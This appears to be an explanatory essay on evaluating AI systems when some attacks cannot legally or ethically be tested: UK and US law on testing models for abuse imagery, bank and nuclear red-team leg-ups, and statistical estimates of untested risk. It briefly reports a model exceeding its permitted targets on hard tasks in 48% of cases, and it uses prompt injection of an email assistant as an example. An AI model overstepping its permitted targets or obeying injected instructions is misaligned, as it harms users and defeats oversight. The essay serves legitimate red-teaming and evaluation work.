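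The Act doesn't say what kind of organisation may apply. The UK government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that ministers could authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. AISI expects few authorisations. Parliament must approve the regulations, but it does not vote on who is authorised.

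The defence can cover three kinds of image: child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography, and non-consensual intimate images. It also extends to some text, such as advice on grooming children, so it could apply to chatbots as well as image models. The Act also creates an offence of possessing an AI model adapted to make abuse images. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet, explains that ministers could let organisations hold such models to find out what the models can do. That may be as useful as testing mainstream products, since offenders build these models for themselves.

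The list does not include hacking, copyright, terrorism or weapons offences. If an authorised tester broke into a company's server to examine its model, this scheme would give them no defence to a computer misuse charge. Ministers can change the list by regulations, which also need Parliament's approval.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and its testing provisions took effect on 29 June, but these only give ministers the power to create a defence. A tester is protected only once ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester by name. The Act sets no deadline for either step, and ministers do not appear to have taken them yet. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide from early July, likewise warns police forces that many parts of the Act still await further rules. Until ministers make the regulations, a British developer that creates an illegal image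 in a test is in much the same position as before.

Once authorised tests begin, they could also show how good the lawful substitutes are. A tester could run component tests and direct tests on the same ten models, then check whether the component results predicted the direct results. Developers in countries without such a defence would at least learn how far to trust the tests they are allowed to run.

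Even direct tests will leave some misuse undetected. AISI warns that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly when offenders can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it.

### The American position

The US has no federal defence for this kind of testing, and its law on the images themselves is less settled than the UK's. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involve no real child, and Congress passed a narrower law the next year. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protects possessing obscene images of this kind privately at home, and prosecutors appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses the differences between the two countries.

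That ruling gives American companies little reassurance. Their testers would be producing images at work, not possessing them at home, and a model may reproduce a real child's face without anyone intending it.

By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing, but state exemptions cannot protect testers from federal charges. Pfefferkorn favours a short federal law limited to this problem. Mithani's article discusses several other options, each with a drawback.

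| Possible protection for US testers | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An act of Congress | Only Congress can repeal it | It has to pass first |
| A public letter from the Justice Department | Quick, and similar to the 2022 policy on hacking | A later administration can withdraw it |
| An executive order | Quick | The next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's AI orders |
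| Private agreements between the department and each company | Terms could suit each company's tests | Too slow to cover many companies |
| More exemptions in state law | Some already exist | Federal law still applies |

OpenAI wants states to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research, and clear federal protection, worked out with the Justice Department, for red teaming that involves images. OpenAI would exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. It has an obvious interest in lowering its own legal risk, but Thorn, which sells no chatbot, describes the same obstacle.

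Another of OpenAI's proposals makes the safe harbour more urgent. OpenAI wants states to make clear that deliberately trying to create abuse material with a prompt is a crime even if the model refuses. That is sensible for offenders, who should not escape because a filter worked, but red teamers also type such prompts deliberately. If a state adopted this rule without the safe harbour, a test could look like a crime even when the model refused. Courts might accept that a tester who hopes for a refusal has no criminal intent, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

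### Objections to letting people test

An offender who wanted abuse images could pose as a safety researcher to gain immunity, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people whom a company employs or has under contract. The UK scheme is stricter, because the government has to authorise testers before they start. Safe harbours for hacking mostly depend instead on a later judgement of whether the researcher behaved well. Approval in advance seems right for abuse images because of the risk of impostors, but it shuts out most independent researchers, who are often the most willing to publish what a company would prefer to keep quiet.

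Testers could also leak the images they create, accidentally or deliberately. Even if the scene were invented, a leak would harm a real child if the model had used that child's face. The British government has promised an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. Ministers will be able to attach conditions to an authorisation and suspend or withdraw it. A developer could reduce the risk further by testing on an isolated computer, using software to classify the images, and deleting each one once its classification is recorded.

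Penalties for testers who break the conditions may be light. The regulations can create new offences, but these can be punished only by a fine. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) repeats the UK government's explanation that it wants some criminal sanction available in case an authorised tester seriously fails to comply. A fine would matter little to a large developer, and much less than losing the defence and so facing prosecution for the original offence. The Act leaves it to the regulations to say when a tester would lose the defence.

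The same committee questioned why one minister in London should hold the power for the whole UK. Both governments replied that a single system would be faster and more consistent, and would spare testers from different rules in different places. The committee noted that separate legislatures can coordinate their rules. Central control could also make it harder to learn what the tests reveal, because the minister who chooses the testers may also want to announce that British AI is safe. Publishing the names of authorised testers and the number of models they have examined would help, without revealing any test methods.

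Pfefferkorn has heard people in Washington argue that a safe harbour would merely help big technology companies, which deserve punishment instead. This is a weak reason to keep the tests illegal, because a company that is free to test can still be sued over what its product does after release, and would find it harder to plead ignorance. A more convincing worry is that big companies could have an advantage in who gets to test. The British scheme may charge fees to cover its costs, and a small developer or a university could find the fee and the security requirements too expensive. Ministers could lower the fees for them, or let them send a model to a charity that is already authorised.

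Some campaigners object that the British law requires too little of developers. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the plan but said that "this cannot be optional", according to BBC News' *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). She wants developers to be required to use the new provision. Her concern is reasonable, because the least careful developers are the least likely to ask for permission to test. With only a few authorised testers, however, a duty on every developer would soon create a queue. Ministers could begin by requiring an authorised tester to examine, before release, image models that have many users or that anyone can download.

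## How can a permitted test stand in for a forbidden attack?

Testers of image models need a change in the law because the forbidden act, creating the image, is also the result they want to observe, and testing components gives only indirect evidence of it. Most other forbidden attacks have several steps, with only one or two of them forbidden. For example, a criminal who wants to bribe an administrator to change the email assistant's settings has to find the administrator, offer the bribe, get him to accept, have the settings changed and collect the mail that the assistant then sends out, all without anyone noticing. A red team may not offer the bribe, but the company can tell one administrator about the test and ask him to make whatever change the testers request. The testers can then carry out all the later steps.

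The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of two numbers:

P(attack succeeds) = P(forbidden step succeeds) × P(the rest succeeds, given that the forbidden step did)

A permitted test can start from the point where the forbidden step has already succeeded. It then estimates how likely the rest of the attack is to succeed, but not how likely the forbidden step was to work. This method works best when the forbidden step comes early and produces something simple, such as a working password, because the company can give the testers exactly what the criminal would have obtained. It works less well when the forbidden step affects how someone behaves later. For example, a volunteer standing in for a blackmailed administrator has no reason to panic and make mistakes, as the real administrator might.

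### How European banks plan the help

Banks have the most developed version of this method, TIBER-EU, which is the ECB's framework for red team tests. The ECB has adopted it for the compulsory tests of the large banks it supervises, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

A test begins with an outside intelligence firm spending four to six weeks researching who might attack the bank, how they usually work, and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords or staff posts online. The firm proposes a range of attack scenarios, and the head of the control team (the few people at the bank who know about the test) chooses at least three. Together, the chosen scenarios must threaten the bank's services, the accuracy of its data and the secrecy of its information. The control team also sets "flags", the objectives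 that testers try to reach in each system.

This order helps with forbidden attacks, because the researchers describe what criminals do before anyone asks what testers may do. But a bribery scenario can still drop out at the selection stage, when the testers advise which scenarios they could carry out. The bank can use leg-ups to keep it.

The ECB therefore requires the control team to start planning leg-ups as soon as it has the scenarios. The testers' plan must describe each expected route, the help they may need along it, and a deadline. If they have not succeeded by the deadline, the control team can provide the help with the agreement of a test manager from the supervising authority. Under the European Commission's rules, there must also be no reasonable alternative.

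The defenders don't know about any of this, so they treat the attack as real. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) tells the control team to step in if the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or report the attack to the police. As a result, the last part of the defenders' response usually goes untested too.

Within four weeks of the end of the attack, the testers write a report that lists every leg-up they received. The defenders, who have now learned about the test, write their own report and compare what they noticed with what the testers did. Within ten weeks, the two teams go through the attack step by step and then hold a joint exercise on whatever the test left open. The bank must also list the leg-ups in its summary for the authority and write a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

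### Which help to give, and which to refuse

Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, runs a national version of the scheme. Its *TIBER-NO Leg-Up Guidance* (2023) gives three reasons for a leg-up: to save time, to save resources, or to make up for ethical limits. Under the ECB's framework, too, moral, ethical and legal limits can make leg-ups necessary. The Norwegian guidance makes ethical limits a separate category, so a bank can record that testers were given a password because they were not allowed to bribe anyone.

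The help itself can be information, access to a system or account, or assistance with a physical task. Norges Bank prefers information to access because it gives the testers less. Its examples pair each kind of help with a condition:

| Help | What it stands in for | When the control team may give it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in on the test knowingly runs the testers' program | An employee who would eventually fall for a phishing email | Repeated emails have failed because staff did not cooperate, and not because security software blocked them |
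| Someone in on the test plants a device in the network | An insider whom the attacker has recruited | The testers cannot carry out the scenario within their ethical limits or resources |
| The readable version of a password that testers have stolen in scrambled form | Expensive computing time | The testers have tried to crack it, and a real attacker could feasibly succeed |
| The name and version of the bank's security software | Knowledge that an attacker could gain with time or money | The testers have repeatedly failed to evade it |

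The condition in the first row prevents the bank from letting testers past a technical defence that worked. But staff who ignore phishing emails are also a defence, and the rule depends on somebody eventually clicking. That is very likely in a large bank. If each employee has a 1% chance of clicking, an attacker who emails 500 of them has a 99% chance of getting at least one click. At a startup with ten employees, the chance would be only about 10%, and the same leg-up would be much harder to justify.

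Norges Bank doesn't allow the control team to switch off security controls, because the test would no longer reflect the real defences. The team also can't give testers direct access to a final flag, because they would have nothing left to test. It can give them access to a critical system only if one of its members knows the system well enough to keep the testers from damaging it.

Even a permitted leg-up can distort the result if the control team prepares it badly. If the team opens an account in a tester's real name, a defender who looks up the name may find a security professional and watch the account closely. If the account looks like one that the IT department uses for tests, defenders may ignore it, which helps the testers unfairly. Norges Bank advises following the normal process for new staff, or reviving the account of someone who has just left. To imitate a bribed employee, borrowing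 a consenting employee's account would probably be better, because it already has a history of ordinary activity.

### A worked example: nine successes in twelve

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether an attacker could steal a protected model by bribing an engineer. Its red team isn't allowed to bribe anyone, so a volunteer engineer lends the testers an account. They run twelve trials, each ending when they reach the model or the defenders stop them. They reach it in nine, or 75%. The company's security staff estimate a 1% to 10% chance that an attacker will recruit such an engineer in a given year without anyone reporting it in time.

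| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the model from the engineer's account | 75% | Measured in twelve trials |
| Chance of a successful recruitment in a year | 1% to 10% | Assumed |
| Chance of losing the model this way in a year | 0.75% to 7.5% | The first row multiplied by the second |

Nine successes in twelve trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 95% for the true success rate, which widens the yearly range to between 0.4% and 9.5%. Running 120 trials with the same success rate would narrow that interval to between 66% and 82%, but the yearly range would still run from about 0.7% to 8.2%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the recruitment figure. After the first dozen trials, the company would do better to spend its money finding out how staff respond to suspicious offers.

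These intervals also assume that the trials are independent. If the testers found one unguarded route and used it nine times, they learned about only that route. The company could learn more from the same twelve trials by varying the account, the starting point and the time of day.

The multiplication also depends on the attacker having just one recruit, who has the same access as the volunteer and only lends an account. A real recruit could do more, such as reassure a suspicious colleague or wait for a holiday when few people are watching, and then 75% would be too low. It would be too high if recruits tended to lose their nerve and confess.

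The test is more useful for comparing defences than for predicting losses. Suppose the company starts requiring a second person's approval for access to the model, and the testers then succeed in only two of twelve trials. The yearly range drops to between 0.17% and 1.7%. The risk from this route falls by about 78% whatever the chance of recruitment is, as long as the new rule doesn't raise that chance. The size of the improvement is uncertain with so few trials, but if the rule had made no difference, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. A manager can therefore decide whether the second approval is worth the trouble without knowing how many engineers would take a bribe.

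### Other substitutes

The engineer's account is an example of assumed breach, a test that starts with the attacker already inside. Companies can also give testers all their code, run joint exercises with the defenders, or talk through an attack in a tabletop exercise.

| Substitute | What it recovers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed breach | How far an intruder gets and whether anyone notices | How likely an attacker is to get in |
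| Full access to code | Flaws that an outsider would need months, or a stolen copy, to find | How long a real attacker would take to find them |
| Joint exercise with defenders | Why an alarm failed, and what a risky attack step would do | How defenders react when nobody has warned them |
| Discussion-based exercise | Who would decide what, including in attacks that nobody may stage | Whether people and machines would do what the participants expect |

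In an assumed breach, testers start inside the system. This saves the time they would have spent getting in, but they learn nothing about the defenses against entry. If the company has never tested those defenses, it should have the testers try to get in for a while first. When the attack would begin with bribery, testers can't try it, so they lose nothing by starting inside.

Giving testers full access to the code makes up for reconnaissance they aren't allowed to do. The ECB wants testers to receive only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical limits. A bribed engineer might well be able to copy the code, so full access can meet that standard in an insider scenario. With the email assistant's code, testers could see exactly what the assistant would let a hostile calendar plug-in do, without touching the plug-in maker's systems. They would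 still have to send the assistant hidden instructions to find out how often it follows them, because nobody can reliably predict that from a language model's code.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022) describes several kinds of joint exercise. In "catch-and-release", the defenders know that a test is under way. When they catch the testers, they report what they found and then unblock the account or machine so that the attack can continue. This suits a test in which the defenders keep stopping the attack near the end and the bank wants to know what the final steps would have done. In a war game, each side knows what the other is trying to achieve.

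The most useful kind of test for forbidden attacks is the collaborative proof-of-concept, in which the two teams gather evidence that an attack would work without carrying it out in full. The ECB suggests it for targets that are out of scope or too fragile to attack. The teams might run one step with dummy data, run another on a test machine, and reason through the rest. They can use a replica network for steps that are too dangerous to run on a live one.

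All of these exercises lose the element of surprise. The European Commission keeps the main test secret because staff who know about it would probably be more alert than usual. During the attack phase, the rules permit joint exercises only as a last resort. Surprise matters less afterwards, and A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* notes that the ECB's 2025 update changed joint exercises at that stage from recommended to mandatory.

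Discussion-based exercises cost the least and have the fewest legal limits. The ECB recommends them for scenarios that are related to a test but outside its scope, and they can include senior managers who could not follow a technical exercise. For threats against staff, they may be the only ethical option. An AI company could ask its managers and security staff what they would do if an engineer reported that a stranger had threatened her child. They might discover that nobody knows whom to call on a Sunday, or that the engineer would keep her access to the model while the company decided what to do. Because the exercise assumes that the engineer reports the threat, it would not test whether a frightened engineer would do so.

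### Inside help in attacks on nuclear plants

The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires American nuclear plants to be able to withstand attackers who have "knowledgeable inside assistance". The insider may help passively, such as by providing information, or actively, such as by disabling alarms or joining in the violence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear power plants' defences with mock commando raids. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains that inspectors first talk through attacks using a model of the site. A mock adversary force with simulated weapons and explosives then tries to reach safety equipment and pretend to destroy enough of it that a real attack would damage the reactor core or spent fuel.

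The mock attackers get much of what a passive insider could tell them, and real terrorists could hardly learn as much without an informer. In a background paper from early 2026, the NRC describes a planning week in which inspectors tour the site and study its written defence strategy. They use what they learn to write the scenarios, which the mock force develops into a detailed plan and rehearses. According to another NRC page, inspectors also draw on earlier inspection reports.

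In these accounts, the NRC does not explain how an exercise represents an insider's active help. An organiser could announce at an agreed moment that an alarm is dead, which would give the attackers the effect of that help without anyone recruiting an insider. This would be a leg-up in the ECB's sense. It is unclear whether inspectors do this, so the nuclear exercises are good evidence that a regulator will give attackers inside knowledge, but not that it has found a good way to imitate an insider who actively helps them.

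The defenders have an advantage too, because they know a raid is coming. The plant keeps its normal guards on duty and uses a second force for the exercise. In one raid GAO observed for a 2006 report, information about the scenario was poorly protected, so the guards may have performed better. For the same reason, an AI company that lends its testers an engineer's account has to keep the loan secret from its defenders.

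### Does the help spoil the test?

The most obvious complaint about leg-ups is that they make an attack look too easy. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, by the security firm mnemonic, which carries out TIBER tests, describes a case open to this complaint. The testers spent weeks attacking a handful of internet-facing servers and found no way in. The control team gave them some information about file locations, but that didn't help either. The testers then asked the control team to install a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a web server. The authority agreed, and the testers used the web shell to complete the whole scenario.

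mnemonic expects some readers to think "but that is cheating". It replies that the purpose is to teach the organisation as much as possible, and that the testers would have learned much less by spending their remaining time on unlikely flaws. The attackers they were imitating often get in this way and have six months to two years, whereas the testers had four to six weeks for each scenario. This is a good reason to continue the test. But the weeks of failure are also a finding, and a favourable one. If a summary said only that testers took over a server and reached their target, it would make the bank look much weaker than the evidence suggests.

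The problem grows with each leg-up, because each one replaces a step whose chance of success is unknown. Suppose a scenario needs two leg-ups, and a real attacker would have a 10% to 50% chance of completing each replaced step. Even if the testers always succeed after the leg-ups, the whole attack would have a 1% to 25% chance of success.

A leg-up can also skip the step at which defenders would have noticed the attack. To deal with this, mnemonic's testers try the step themselves before asking for help. In one scenario they spent a week looking for their target inside the network, to give the defenders a fair chance to detect the search, before asking for its address. The testers also choose help that leaves the same traces as a real attack. They once controlled a server that certain administrators occasionally used. The control team had an administrator with equivalent access log in, and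 the testers stole the digital ticket that the login created. The defenders could then look for signs of the theft, which would not have existed if the testers had been given a password instead.

Neither method works fully for bribery. Testers are not allowed to try bribery first, and no permitted substitute produces the most important trace, an employee reporting the offer to the security team. The worked example therefore counts only recruitments that nobody reports in time. The company has to estimate the chance of such a recruitment separately, perhaps from how many staff report a harmless but suspicious offer. All three leg-ups that mnemonic describes in detail saved time or resources, so they show that the method is practical but are weak evidence of how well it imitates an attack that ethics forbids.

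Managers may also dismiss the result as unfair, as some officials did when weapons testers used inside information. It is best to settle what counts as fair before anyone knows the result. A TIBER plan sets out in advance the help testers are likely to get, and someone outside the bank has to approve it. The NRC gives plant operators two weeks between planning and exercise, rising to three in 2027, to challenge anything in a scenario that they consider unrealistic, so operators who let a scenario stand have little reason to complain about it after losing.

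How well a test can stand in for an attack also depends a lot on what happens to an organization that does badly. TIBER tests have no pass or fail, so a bank has less reason to resist giving the testers a leg-up. The NRC rates its exercises as effective, ineffective or indeterminate, and an ineffective one counts against the plant. In July 2025 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises and leave them to operators. As a fallback, it proposed that operators write the detailed scenarios while the NRC sets the main terms and keeps final approval. The NRC's staff have since proposed an option that gives operators a larger role.

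Operators know their plants well and might write more realistic scenarios, but they would also benefit from imagining an insider who gives attackers little help. An AI company faces the same temptation when it chooses whose account to lend the testers. If it picks a new recruit with access to almost nothing, the testers will probably fail, and the company will learn very little about what a bribed senior engineer could do. The testers or an outside body should choose the role, and the company should have to give a reason if it refuses.

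### Do these tests change decisions?

Some evidence, mostly from nuclear plants, suggests that mock attacks reveal weaknesses that discussions and written plans miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that inspectors watching mock raids gave plants feedback on how guards move and identify targets, to reduce the danger of guards shooting one another. That problem would be hard to spot in a discussion. The NRC also says the raids still reveal weaknesses that are not readily visible in security plans. Inspectors check that operators enter these weaknesses in their programme for correcting faults.

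Over two decades, the NRC has found fewer weaknesses in the plants' defensive strategies. Better defences are a likely reason, but guards may also have become better at exercises, and the NRC is judging its own programme. The NRC also does not separate the effect of the attackers' inside knowledge from everything else about the raids.

Less evidence is public for banks. The ECB requires a repair plan after every test, but these plans are confidential, and mnemonic does not report what its client changed after the web shell test. An AI developer could easily produce better evidence. Before the testers borrow the engineer's account, the developer's managers could write down how much they plan to spend on defending against insider threats in the coming year, then compare that with what they spend after seeing the result.

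## How can evaluators estimate and report what they could not test?

Managers who decide how much to spend on insider threats also need some idea of how many weaknesses their testers never had a chance to find. Security researchers have borrowed capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of animals when they cannot catch them all. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62, six of them marked. If about the same share of all the pond's frogs are marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs. Geer suggested treating software flaws as the frogs and separate penetration tests as the catches.

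Suppose two red teams test the company's email assistant without talking to each other. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The teams found 50 different flaws between them, so about 10 seem to remain. But suppose an attacker could reach another 30 flaws only by methods the teams were forbidden to use, such as taking over the plug-in maker. Neither team could find any of those 30, so they don't affect the three numbers in the formula. The estimate stays at 60 although the true total is 90, and the company thinks about 10 flaws remain when there are 40.

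### Why teams under the same rules share a blind spot

Capture–recapture assumes that the biologist is equally likely to catch any frog. A ban breaks this assumption because no team that obeys it can find certain flaws, however many teams take part.

Hiring different people helps with other gaps. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public red-teaming exercises designed partly to answer the complaint that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm. One exercise enrolled 457 people in the United States. A group that size brings experience that a company team lacks, but everyone worked within three set scenarios, such as getting a film guide to reveal spoilers, so they could not find flaws that those scenarios could not expose.

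The estimate also comes out too low when some permitted flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that half of the 60 permitted flaws are easy, and each team finds 90% of the easy flaws but only 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team then finds 30 flaws, and 24.6 of these are found by both teams, so the formula gives a total of about 37 instead of 60. The teams look more thorough than they were because they mostly found the same easy flaws.

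Geer proposes using three or more independent tests, which better shows how much harder some flaws are to find than others. However, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* that when some members of a population are very hard to catch, very different estimates of the hidden part can fit the same records equally well. They therefore recommend estimating only the "observable" population, the members whose chance of being caught at least once is above some threshold. A red team that followed this advice would report about 60 flaws "findable under these rules" and make no claim about the total.

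Giving one team wider permission can correct the estimate. Suppose the plug-in maker lets the second team attack its servers, and that team still finds half of all the flaws. It now finds 45 of the 90, including 20 that the first team also found, so the estimate is 40 × 45 / 20 = 90. But the second team has to be as good at finding the 30 newly reachable flaws as the others. If it found only 5 of those 30, the estimate would be 70. A supplier can give this permission for its own systems, but nobody can get it for bribery.

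A company can also plant known flaws and measure what share its testers find, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes. If it planted some where the rules keep testers out, the testers would find none of them. This would confirm that the test couldn't detect flaws there, but the company still wouldn't know how many real flaws are there.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

Evaluators can estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, rather than count the remaining flaws. A simple method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 30 kinds of failure each appeared only once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 3%.

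Developers tend to check their estimate of the chance of a new kind of failure repeatedly and stop testing when they like the result, which makes ordinary error margins too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a method that resembles a series of bets. An imaginary gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit. Sessions that show nothing new increase the gambler's winnings, and large winnings are strong evidence that the chance is that low. The stated confidence level holds however often the developer checks. On recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was under 10%.

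Li and colleagues also allow the test's mix of tasks to differ from that of real use, if the difference is known and limited. They give extra weight to whatever the test under-represents, so a task that makes up 10% of real use and 2% of the test counts five times. But if supplier attacks are 30% of real attacks and 0% of the test, the weight would be 30 divided by zero. A developer could still use the method on the permitted attacks, but the guarantee would cover only those. The method also assumes that the mix of real tasks is fixed, but attackers change their tactics.

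### Putting bounds on the untested part

Evaluators can still give a range for the overall risk. Suppose the tested threat classes make up 70% of the threat, weighted by how likely attackers are to use each class, and attacks in those classes succeeded 5% of the time. If every untested attack would fail, the overall success rate is 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%. If every untested attack would succeed, it is 3.5% + 30%, or 33.5%. In general, if w is the tested share and r is the success rate measured there,

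wr ≤ overall success rate ≤ wr + (1 − w)

The range is 1 − w wide no matter how precisely the team measures r, so sending ten times as many hostile emails would still leave a range of 30 percentage points.

The 70% is an estimate. If the tested share could be anywhere from 50% to 80%, the range widens to between 2.5% and 52.5%. This range can still support decisions, though managers may find it too wide to be useful. For example, if the tested share is 70% and repairs cut the success rate in the tested part from 5% to 1%, overall success falls by 2.8 percentage points. This holds whatever the success rate in the untested part, as long as that rate doesn't change and attackers don't switch routes.

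Substitute tests can lower the upper bound of the range. An attack that requires a bribe followed by a theft can't succeed more often than the theft alone would. Suppose the untested 30% consists entirely of insider attacks, and testers using an account lent by a volunteer reach their target in 40% of trials. The upper bound drops from 33.5% to 3.5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%, without any estimate of how many employees would take a bribe. This assumes that a bribed employee would be no more useful to an attacker than the volunteer was to the testers.

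Incident data can narrow the range further. If records from similar companies suggested that insider attacks succeed between 5% and 20% of the time, the overall rate would lie between 5% and 9.5%. A report should give both the wide and narrow ranges and state the extra assumption behind the narrow one.

Expert judgement can fill the same gap, but experts may disagree a lot, as RAND's did about human intelligence. If one expert thinks insider attacks succeed 2% of the time and another says 50%, the evaluator should report a range of 4.1% to 18.5%, because an average would hide the disagreement. The company could also ask its experts to predict the results of the permitted tests before running them. An expert who is badly wrong about prompts probably deserves less trust about bribes, though the two kinds of knowledge differ.

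### How hidden incidents distort the estimate

Victims often fail to notice or prefer not to report the same kinds of attacks that tests exclude. Suppose attackers make 70 attempts through the tested routes and 30 through insiders, and the records capture 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The records would then contain 56 attempts through the tested routes and 3 through insiders, so insiders would appear to make up 5% of attempts instead of 30%. If 5% of attempts through the tested routes succeed and the insider success rate is unknown, an evaluator using the recorded shares would report an overall success rate between 4.7% and 9.8%. The actual shares give a much wider range, 3.5% to 33.5%, so the true rate could be more than three times the highest rate the evaluator reported.

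Experts have the same problem if they base their judgement on cases they have read about. A company can reduce it by asking how long known insider cases went undetected. If several went undetected for years, there are probably more that nobody has found.

Records of AI incidents are especially patchy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report incidents inconsistently, which makes them hard to compare. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) gathered 52 publicly reported safety incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. The two counts measure different things, and an injected prompt may do no damage,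 but the difference suggests that detailed public accounts cover only a small part of what happens.

### Comparing old test reports with later incidents

A company can learn which threat classes its tests miss by comparing past test reports with later incidents. For each incident, reviewers decide whether testers found the flaw, tested that class but missed the flaw, excluded the class because of a rule, or never considered it. A missed flaw calls for more time or better testers, an excluded class calls for a substitute test or a change to the rule, and a class nobody considered calls for better planning. If testers did find the flaw, the company has to ask why nobody fixed it.

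Two reviewers should classify the incidents separately, because hindsight makes almost any failure look like something the testers should have tried. They also need old reports that list what the rules excluded, because otherwise they cannot tell an exclusion from an oversight.

Even then, the results need careful reading. Companies fix the flaws that testers find, so later incidents will cluster in the excluded classes, as in the invented example of the email assistant. This will happen even if attackers have no preference for those classes. The cluster shows where the remaining risk is, but not that the rule excluding those classes was wrong.

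Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI red teams and the attacks they are not allowed to attempt. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that their results are not validated against data on real incidents. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* instead assesses whether safeguards around the model, such as permission checks and output filters, would have prevented its 52 incidents. It classifies 40 as fully preventable. That may be too many, since the paper argues for such safeguards and prevention looks easier in hindsight.

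Williams and colleagues at OpenAI came closest, with their forecasts of how models behave after release. They later check for any important kind of misbehaviour missing from their pre-release list. For GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new kind would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, and their audit of real conversations found none. Other developers could copy this design, but it covers only ordinary use and would miss an attack that leaves no trace in those conversations, such as bribing an engineer.

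Developers also learn from incidents less formally. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, both without the product's safeguards. At a 48% failure rate, even a small test of this kind would have exposed the problem before the incident. The law does not seem to have prevented such a test, so not running one earlier was probably an oversight.

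The 0% is harder to interpret. If the test had 100 cases, a model with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. A developer that builds a test from an incident may also train its next model on similar situations, which would make the score a poor guide to how the model behaves in different ones.

### A template for the report

Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists questions to answer before, during and after a test, such as which methods the testers may use and who will see the results. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, recommends that reports state what was out of scope, who chose and paid the evaluators, and which parts of the system the provider did not disclose. The template in the table builds on these lists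 and adds the reason for each ban. The last column shows the template filled in for the email assistant.

| Entry | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat classes considered | Every route the planners discussed, whether or not anyone tested it | Hidden instructions in email, a hostile plug-in, a bribed administrator, a false call to the help desk |
| Forbidden methods and reasons | Each ban, who imposed it and whether they could lift it | Bribery: criminal law. The plug-in maker's servers: the maker refused consent. Calls to the help desk: a manager's decision, which the company could reverse |
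| Substitutes used | The permitted test, and the step it skipped | An administrator who knew about the test changed settings on request, which does not show whether one would take a bribe |
| Remaining uncertainty | A range, with its assumptions | Between 3.5% and 33.5% of attacks succeed, if the tested routes make up 70% of the threat |
| Claims the test cannot support | Conclusions that readers might wrongly draw | "The assistant stops 95% of attacks" |

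If a report gives the reason for each exclusion, readers can tell which gaps are unavoidable. "Out of scope" can cover both bribery, which the law forbids, and help-desk calls, which the company forbids but could allow.

The last entry is there because people repeat a test's headline figure without its conditions. NIST set a good example in a pilot programme by stating that its red teaming was not designed to mimic real-world use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes similar demands of benchmarks. It examines how well one benchmark, AIR 2024, documents its blind spots, and suggests reporting its results as estimates with uncertainty bounds, weighted by how common each harm is in practice.

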